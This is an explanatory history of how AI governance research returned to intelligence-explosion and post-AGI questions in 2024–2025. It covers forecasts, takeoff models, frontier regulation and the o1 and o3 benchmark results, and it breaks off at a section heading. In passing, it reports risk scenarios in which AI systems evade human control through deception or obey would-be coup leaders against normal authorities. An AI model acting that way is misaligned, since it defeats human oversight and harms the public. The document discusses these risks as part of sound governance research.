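# AI company leaders' AGI predictions and the return of intelligence-explosion governance research, 2024–2025

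## What AI governance researchers had set aside by 2023

AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and agreements might steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, some researchers in this young field turned from work on regulating existing AI models to planning for far more capable systems and for the world after their arrival. In the same months, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, said that such systems were a few years away, and new OpenAI models made large gains on tests of reasoning. The researchers were returning to questions that the field's founding documents had addressed but that the field had set aside by 2023 for more immediate work.

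### Terms and origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, including among company executives, and the choice of definition can move a prediction by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers as an example. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

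In this field, a *timeline* is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Arrival may mean that such a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, that it is widely deployed, or that it measurably changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

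An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capability that begins once AI does much of the work of research, including AI research. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later treated this as a problem of reinvestment, asking how much further capability a system gains when it uses a given gain to improve itself. Progress accelerates if each gain leads to a larger one but dwindles if each leads to a smaller one, however capable the first machine was.

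The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether people could set the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion to make it survivable, and argued that human extinction was a plausible default outcome. Part of his case was that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine need not have any goals its makers would approve of. Bostrom was mostly concerned with the machine itself. The political side of the problem, now often called post-AGI governance, covers the institutions, laws and distribution of power that people would need during and after the arrival of AGI.

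### The long-term agenda

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a group led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe took up the political side of AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said the group had almost a dozen people. He was still drafting a research agenda at the time, and published it in August 2018 as *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018).

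The document is long and, by Dafoe's own account, a "firehose" of questions. In one scenario, he imagined a leading AI lab concluding, a year after he wrote, that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering and perhaps AI research. He asked what the lab and governments should do. Dafoe defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. He named four routes to catastrophe: totalitarian rule made unshakeable by surveillance and automated weapons, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to trade what they care about for power.

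Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared each to a part of building a city. Work on the *technical landscape* is like studying the price and strength of steel; for AI, it includes how quickly and broadly capabilities will advance. *AI politics* is like studying the rival motives of developers, residents and businesses; for AI, these are the motives of firms and states that might race one another. *AI ideal governance* is like the master plan, which sets out what people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

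Dafoe took no firm position on how fast change would come. He listed an intelligence explosion as one of several mechanisms for rapid progress, but noted that skeptics could point out that most technological advances are gradual, uneven and widely spread. His dates came from a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would surpass humans at all tasks within ten years, and about a 25 percent chance within twenty. He warned that the respondents had no known skill at forecasting.

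Power was central to Dafoe's agenda. He asked how a governing institution could resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of a majority, and he sketched four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorize sanctions, a third would have the means to enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the development of dangerous AI directly, as American planners once proposed for atomic energy. He thought the standards body was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. But even then, when post-AGI governance was in favor, he wrote that ideal governance was the least developed cluster, both in his document and among people working on AI governance generally.

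One suggestion in that cluster did become a detailed proposal. Dafoe observed that because nobody yet knew who would own the wealth that advanced AI might create, people might agree more readily now than later to share it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn, Dafoe and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a contract. An AI company would promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only an economically transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. The money would go to humanity broadly, and in particular to repairing harm caused by the breakthrough, such as mass unemployment.

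The pledge works like an income tax with rates that rise by bracket, but the brackets are shares of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That profit is about 1.9 percent of world output, and the amount the company owes is calculated by bracket as follows.

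| Slice of profit, as share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

In 2019, a company might have signed because the expected cost looked low. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance that a given firm would ever earn such profits, and discounted the distant payments at 10 percent a year. This brought the expected cost down to about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away in cash. They also used the low expected cost to argue that American corporate law would allow the pledge, much as it allows a young company to grant stock options that may later be worth billions.

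*The Windfall Clause* granted that taxing windfall profits might well be better than a pledge, but argued that a pledge needs the consent of a few firms instead of a political majority and can send money across borders. It had a weaker answer to the worry that a company that rich might break its promise. Its estimate of the pledge's cost also depends on AGI being improbable for any one firm and far away. A company that expected such profits within five years would face a much higher expected cost.

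### The turn to frontier regulation

By 2023 the most visible work in the field was on a different subject. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, launching cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. They did not think any deployed model had yet reached this level.

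The case for special rules rested on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model. Models also spread, as in early 2023, when users posted the weights (the learned parameters) of Meta's LLaMa model online within a week of its announcement, against Meta's terms. Regulation that covers only particular uses, such as policing or medicine, would miss much of this risk, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development.

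Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments help write safety standards, require companies to report on their development work, and make sure that companies comply. Governments might start with voluntary certification and move on to fines, or to a license for releasing a model and possibly for developing one. A development license would matter because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because a company may use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023 and reserved it for the most dangerous activities. They mentioned 10^26 computing operations in training as one possible threshold, but conceded that better algorithms would, over time, produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

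Under the standards, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and for controllability, and let outside experts examine them. They would match the release to the risk, from no extra restrictions to no release at all, and repeat a lighter assessment every three months or so afterwards. Governments were already moving in this direction. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, lists risk assessments and security measures among the requirements that developers could face, and cites British guidance and an American executive order from 2023, as well as the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

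The proposals omit a good deal of Dafoe's agenda. Anderljung and colleagues listed the pace of AI progress as an uncertainty that affects how urgently governments should act, but they did not work through what a regulator would do if AI began to speed up AI research. They discussed concentrated power chiefly as a possible side effect of regulation, since licenses might entrench the companies that hold them and governments might abuse their new authority. They did not take up the larger question of who should hold power in a world with AGI. None of their main proposals concerns profit sharing, although they did favor wide access to AI systems with low risks and high benefits.

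Ignorance of the older questions cannot explain the gap, because three of the six lead authors in 2023 had worked on them. Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who both worked at OpenAI by then, had co-written the Windfall Clause, and the economist Anton Korinek had co-written a 2017 paper on AI and the distribution of income.

### Why the emphasis changed, and what continued

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for acting when they did. AI had improved faster on standard tests than forecasters expected, and they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous. Politicians and the public had become receptive; in one American poll in the spring of 2023, 70 percent of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. Because a regulatory system takes years to build and the technology moves quickly, they thought it unwise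 to wait for certainty.

These are reasons to regulate soon, but they don't justify setting AGI aside, and Anderljung and colleagues did not claim that they did. They called frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies and acknowledged that it would not address many harms. Faster progress than expected could just as easily have led researchers back to studying the intelligence explosion, as it later did. The emphasis most likely changed because governments in 2023 were asking for rules about models that already existed or soon would, and people who had spent years on AI policy could supply them. There was also some continuity with earlier work. In 2018 Dafoe had hoped to build the right principles into institutions early, while the stakes were low, and he considered safety standards the most feasible item on his list.

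Some researchers kept working on the older questions. *Democratising AI* (March 2023) discusses how to spread the profits of AI widely and treats the Windfall Clause as a live option. Forecasting also continued, much of it in or around Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, published a model in 2023 of how fast AI might advance once it helped with its own development. A review by the research group Epoch AI collected the main forecasts as of about the end of 2022. Those based on the judgment of experts or skilled forecasters had median dates between 2039 and 2060 for AGI or AI of comparable impact. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose earlier model had given 2052, had moved her own median to 2040. The revival after 2023 was therefore mainly a change in the field's priorities, since the ideas had stayed in circulation.

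### Three possible causes of the return

The statements of AI company leaders are the most conspicuous possible cause of the revival, though forecasts and measurements made outside the companies may also have contributed. Executives see models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also raise money on the promise of what those models will become, and outsiders could not check their predictions at the time.

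Researchers may instead have responded to what the models did. When a released model solves problems its predecessors could not, anyone can examine that evidence, whatever the model's maker says about the future. But the first report of a new model's score often comes from the company that built it. Researchers may also have been influenced by outside forecasters, some of whom, like Cotra, had moved their forecast dates earlier well before the executives made their predictions in 2024 and 2025.

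In practice the three are hard to separate. A forecaster who shortens a timeline after reading a developer's test results is not paid by the company but still depends on its data. The line between companies and researchers was also blurred, since staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Dates can settle some cases, because research under way in January 2024 cannot have been a response to a model that OpenAI announced that September.

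## January to August 2024: the return begins before the reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. By then a few researchers had already returned to studying the intelligence explosion. They had produced a mathematical model of it, a list of governance projects and a book-length forecast of AGI by 2027, and some of them were starting a research group.

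### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson had built the mathematical model while working on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which studied when and how advanced AI might arrive. He posted a draft in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4. In March, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosted a talk on the draft, eighteen months before the release of o1.

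In the finished report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so the starting point is AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. A task counts only if organizations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority, and if there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does it.

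The calculation depends on how far AI has to advance and how fast it advances. Davidson measured how far in effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for a given result, effective compute doubles even though the chips are the same. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them.

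The evidence for this figure was thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the distance. He also extrapolated from the link between brain size and IQ, "heroically" by his own admission, and got about two orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

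The speed depends on three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute of the largest training run = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates therefore add together. In a simple version where people do all the research, Davidson got an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about eight years.

Davidson then added the feedback from automation. When AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1−*x*). Output rises further because AI workers soon outnumber the people they replaced, but the tasks still left to people limit the gain. Under his best guess about how strict that limit is, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1−*x*)³, however many copies of the AI are running.

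| Share of tasks automated | Smallest boost to output | Largest boost to output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | about 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

These are short-run boosts, and part of the gain fades as new ideas become harder to find. In the full model, the amount of equipment and computing available for experiments also limits progress.

Each step of the simulation starts from the largest training run so far, whose effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. AI then does that share of the work in chip design, algorithm research and the wider economy. Chips and algorithms improve faster and more money is available for training, so the next run is larger and AI can do more tasks. With Davidson's best guesses, this feedback cut the crossing time from about twelve years to five. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulation many times with different assumptions,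 which gave a median crossing time of about three years. The crossing took under ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth.

Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, less than a year after that. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but fast and terrifying.

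A fast takeoff need not come soon. Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's model but still two decades away. A reader in 2023 could have accepted his case for preparing without believing any executive's prediction. The model's main weakness is its estimate of how far AI capabilities must advance during takeoff, which rests on loose analogies. The model also leaves out any shortage of training data and the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it.

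### An agenda before the forecasts

On January 3, 2024, Lukas Finnveden, another Open Philanthropy researcher, released a series of research ideas titled *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (Finnveden 2024). Finnveden chose projects that would be especially valuable if AI transformed the world within about ten years. "Non-alignment" meant that the projects were not mainly about making AI systems do what people intend.

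The governance part of the series starts from the possibility of technology advancing thirty times faster than today, which would produce a century of inventions in a few years. Finnveden worried about who would hold power in those years. A leader who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of subordinates, who can refuse, but AI systems trained to obey might not refuse. He suggested deciding in advance what such systems should do when the normal authorities disagree, and ensuring that no small group of employees could secretly retrain them.

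Finnveden also proposed rules for nations. One would forbid any country or company to start an intelligence explosion alone, unless another had already begun or most nations agreed. Another would cap technological and economic growth at five times its 2023 pace. He imagined a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, drawn from nations in proportion to population, to decide how to handle the rest of the explosion and what to do afterward. These proposals made Dafoe's questions about power more practical. Forethought, the research group that now hosts the series, updated it in May 2025, so some of these details may not have been in the original.

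Finnveden credited the discussion behind the convention idea to Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In April 2024 MacAskill said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he had a new research project, which he was calling "post-AGI governance" or the governance of explosive growth.

MacAskill explained the change in an 80,000 Hours interview in 2025. He had once doubted that the present was an especially important time in history, partly because technological progress had been steady for a century. He came to think that people who reasoned from the details of what drives a trend had predicted better than people who expected the broad pattern to continue, citing Covid-19, solar power and AI. He now took seriously the chance of human-level AI within three to five years, pointing to the growth of computing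 and algorithmic efficiency and to AI models' results on tests of machine-learning research.

He did not cite company heads' predicted dates when he explained his change of mind. He also volunteered that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views. But he gave this explanation in 2025, and he may have learned of some of the evidence he cited after he had changed direction.

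### Aschenbrenner's forecast

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He said he was fired for seeking comments from outside experts on a safety document, The New Atlantis reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. On June 4 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", meaning AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

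In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he added up the orders of magnitude gained in training compute and algorithmic efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and projected future gains. Epoch AI estimated that compute and efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 |
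| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | raw model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

"Unhobbling" was his word for removing obvious limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it a web browser or letting it work through a problem in steps. He couldn't put these gains on the same scale as the others, but he had evidence that they were large. METR, which evaluates AI models, had tested several versions built on the same GPT-4 base. The base model alone completed 5 percent of the tasks, the version OpenAI first released 20 percent, and one with further training and better tools nearly 40 percent.

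Aschenbrenner saw a large opportunity in test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like months of thought. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its own mistakes. Three months later, OpenAI announced a model trained in a similar way.

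The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that automated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred then at a leading lab. His argument requires only that this workforce speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. A decade of progress, about five orders of magnitude, would then take a year.

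Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was the shortage of computing power for experiments, since automated researchers would have no more of it than people would. His friend James Bradbury had pointed out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the most advanced models, probably because they lack computing power, so extra researchers may not help much. Aschenbrenner replied that academics also lack the labs' accumulated know-how, and that until recently most of them had not worked on language models. He thought automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI labs had agreed that most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative tests.

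The explosion might also stall as ideas became harder to find. In a rough calculation responding to this objection, Aschenbrenner took the trend rate, at which algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years, and guessed that research effort at a leading lab had grown about tenfold over such a period. If algorithms that are 100 times better allow 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, progress speeds up. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings in the quality of algorithms. Any figure above one would sustain the process if computing for experiments were no constraint, so his estimate left a smaller margin than Aschenbrenner's. Both men were guessing at how much research effort had gone into past gains.

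### The weakest step

The growth in computing was the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case, because anyone could check Epoch AI's published estimates. His inference from that growth to AI that could do people's jobs was much weaker. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and inferred that another jump of the same size would probably produce something like an expert. He had no common scale for measuring models and schoolchildren, and he conceded that such comparisons were "difficult and flawed".

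Davidson's figures show how much depends on this step. His best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 computing operations with 2020 algorithms. GPT-4 took at most about 4 × 10^25, and better algorithms had made each operation perhaps 10 to 100 times more effective. Another five orders of magnitude would bring the total to at most 4 × 10^32. That is near the level at which Davidson expected AI to manage 20 percent of cognitive tasks, but at least 2,500 times less than his estimate for AGI. Davidson was very unsure of that estimate, but to predict AGI by 2027, Aschenbrenner had to assume either that it needs far less computing than Davidson guessed or that unhobbling would make up the difference.

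Trent Kannegieter (2024) criticized the same step that August in *AI Timelines and National Security*. He wrote that GPT-4 could not do many jobs that a competent high-schooler can, and that it invented facts in a way few students would. The best score by an AI system on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, was 43 percent, while people averaged 84 percent. He argued that an automated researcher that made up even a small share of its findings would soon be building on false results, yet Aschenbrenner mentioned hallucination only once. Kannegieter also contrasted the 2027 date with a survey published that January, in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that work like theirs could be automated by about 2060.

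Kannegieter was just as critical of how Aschenbrenner handled the coming shortage of training data. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that progress might stall when companies ran out of internet text. He answered partly by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that this would not stop progress, and partly by observing that the field had overcome every earlier obstacle. Kannegieter described this answer as faith that researchers would find a solution.

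Kannegieter wrote flatly that language models cannot reason, and reasoning models made several of his examples outdated within months. But his complaint about the structure of Aschenbrenner's argument was fair. Aschenbrenner had good evidence that the inputs to AI were growing, but much less evidence that they would produce an automated researcher by 2027. Kannegieter also reviewed Davidson's report, giving five arguments for longer timelines, and published the review with Davidson's encouragement.

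### Insider or outsider?

Aschenbrenner no longer worked for an AI company in June 2024, so his forecast was technically an outsider's. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). But he had left OpenAI only about two months earlier, and he thanked Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led his old team. OpenAI must already have been working on o1 while he was there, so his passage on test-time compute may draw on what he saw, although he did not say so. He also stood to gain if investors believed him.

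His evidence was similarly mixed. Outsiders could verify the growth in computing and much of the improvement in algorithms. He relied on the opinions of people inside the companies where public evidence was lacking, on the data shortage and on how efficiently automated researchers could experiment. His date of 2027 depends on both kinds of evidence, so it isn't an independent check on company leaders' predictions.

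The essays also approached governance differently from Finnveden's. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. If he was right, the licensing and testing rules that governance researchers had been designing for private companies would soon matter much less.

### Forethought begins

MacAskill and Davidson started Forethought in mid-2024 with Amrit Sidhu-Brar and Max Dalton, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. The project grew out of Google documents and a series of seminars. The founders used the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had also been involved with, to handle administration. They cited the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford had closed in April 2024, and Davidson's old team at Open Philanthropy as models for the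 new group.

The public launch came on March 11, 2025, together with a long paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The founders said they wanted to study explosive growth and short timelines, including ideas that seemed too strange for ordinary policy debate, and to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. They gave "modal timelines" of two to eight years to mostly automated AI research, or 2027 to 2033. A modal date is the single most likely one, and the median can be much later if the forecaster also allows for much later arrival, so these timelines are not directly comparable with the 2043 median from Davidson's model. The founders also published them after o1 and its successor o3 had appeared, so they are poor evidence of what the founders believed when they began.

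Two wealthy donors had already funded Forethought's work until about March 2026, and the founders were looking for another $1–2 million. They did not name the donors, so outsiders could not tell whether either had a stake in an AI company. By late 2025, Forethought had raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions, and Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was recommending it to other funders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, called Forethought a spiritual successor to the two groups its founders had taken as models.

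### What the dates rule out

This early work predates o1, so o1 could not have caused it. Only Davidson's draft also predates GPT-4, which may well have influenced the people who took up the subject in 2024.

The company leaders' predictions are harder to rule out as an influence. Amodei had said in 2023 that AI on the level of a well-educated person might be only two or three years away, so a researcher choosing a new subject in early 2024 could have had such a prediction in mind. Davidson's argument did not depend on one, and Finnveden asked only what would be worth doing if AI transformed the world within about a decade. MacAskill gave other reasons, though he may not have known or reported everything that influenced him.

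These researchers also influenced one another's views. Carl Shulman, who had written about the intelligence explosion for years, supplied many of the core ideas in Davidson's model, and both Finnveden and Aschenbrenner thanked him. Aschenbrenner commented on Davidson's report and later cited its findings to support his own forecast. The early return was the work of this small circle, and the researchers who followed in 2025 may have had different reasons for taking up the subject.

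## September to December 2024: what o1 and o3 scored, and who measured it

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and opened an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users. On December 20 it announced a successor, o3, but published only test scores. The public could not use o3 until April 2025. Researchers who took up the intelligence explosion in 2025 therefore had evidence that the small circle studying it in early 2024 had lacked. Most of this evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. On two of the six main tests, outside groups later found that the released o3 scored far lower than announced in December.

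### How a reasoning model is trained

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. A reasoning model then undergoes lengthy reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes this stage only in outline. The model writes a long "chain of thought" before it answers, and training makes it better at correcting mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and switching approach. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users, partly for competitive reasons.

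The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied the missing detail in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model called R1 and described its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with a simpler experiment, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers, such as a math answer that matched the known result or code that passed a set of tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not constrain the reasoning itself.

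For each problem the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the text of the right attempts a little more likely and that of the wrong ones a little less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

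R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek had shown it no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. These changes probably occurred because attempts that included a check caught more errors and earned the reward more often, so training made such attempts more likely.

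R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and further training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

### What more computing bought

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning and for each answer. Its charts plot computing on a logarithmic scale, so each further equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing rather than adding a fixed amount.

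More training helps because the model makes more attempts and the algorithm reinforces more of the successful ones. More test-time compute allows a longer chain of thought, in which the model can check a result and start again. It also allows many attempts at the same problem, which helps if something can pick out the right answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74 percent on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

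OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limits as human contestants of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. The system generated thousands of candidate programs, chose which to submit, and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting programs at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, which shows that the model could already write programs good enough for gold but the system could not reliably select them within the 50-submission limit.

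OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 later scored 396 points on the same problems within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI's engineers had built an elaborate procedure to choose the earlier system's submissions, but for o3 they submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computing. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two outputs. OpenAI had not programmed this habit, which emerged during reinforcement learning.

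### The announced scores

In September OpenAI compared o1 with its own earlier model, GPT-4o, rather than its rivals' best models. On a single attempt, o1 scored 74.4 percent on the AIME, while GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, o1 scored 77.3 percent and GPT-4o 50.6 percent. On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1's rating of 1,673 put it in the 89th percentile of human competitors, and GPT-4o's rating of 808 put it in the 11th.

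OpenAI ran five of the six tests covered in the December announcement. The nonprofit ARC Prize ran the sixth, a set of visual puzzles, and published the result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Test | What it contains | o1 | Best earlier score | o3, December 2024 | Who ran o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 78.0% | 78.3% (o1-preview) | 87.7% | OpenAI |
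| AIME 2024 | 30 problems from a high-school mathematics exam | 83.3% | 93% (o1, choosing among 1,000 attempts) | 96.7% | OpenAI |
| Codeforces | Simulated programming contests, scored as a rating | 1,891 | 2,214 (o1 adapted for contests) | 2,727 | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems reported in open-source software | 48.9% | about 55% | 71.7% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 visual puzzles kept off the public internet | 32% | 53% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | ARC Prize |
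| FrontierMath | Hundreds of research-level mathematics problems | none announced | about 2% | 25.2% | OpenAI |

Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded the charts for the first three tests as OpenAI showed them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the FrontierMath result, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gave the SWE-bench Verified score. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a researcher achieved the previous best score on ARC-AGI-1 by combining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search program.

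The o1 scores in the charts for the AIME and GPQA Diamond match those OpenAI got in September by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, which overstate how well o1 would do on one try. If OpenAI scored o3 the same way, its 96.7 percent on the AIME, or 29 of 30 problems, is also an overstatement.

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Specialists wrote the questions so that capable outsiders could not answer them by searching the web. Such outsiders averaged 34 percent on the full test after spending more than half an hour per question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the Diamond subset keeps only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts' scores are not a fair human baseline for the subset, because their correct answers were used to select it. OpenAI recruited other people with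 PhDs, reported that they scored about 70 percent, and announced that o1 had beaten them. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a person with a PhD in every respect. o1 improved on GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 24 in chemistry and fewer than 8 in biology.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to paid work. Each task gives the model a description of a real problem in one of twelve Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, some of which check that the change has not broken anything else. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI itself produced this version in August 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an older set. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score among widely used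 models before o3, at 51.8 percent.

Epoch AI later compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer, and found no significant difference for any of them. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the company reported 85.7 percent and Epoch AI measured 84.5 percent. The comparison covered only one test and did not include o1 or o3, but it is a reason to treat the GPQA figures in the table as roughly accurate.

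The released o3 did nearly as well as the December version on some tests. Beebom reports scores of 83.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, down 4.4 points, and 69.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, down 2.6 points. The gaps were large on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath.

### ARC Prize's two tests

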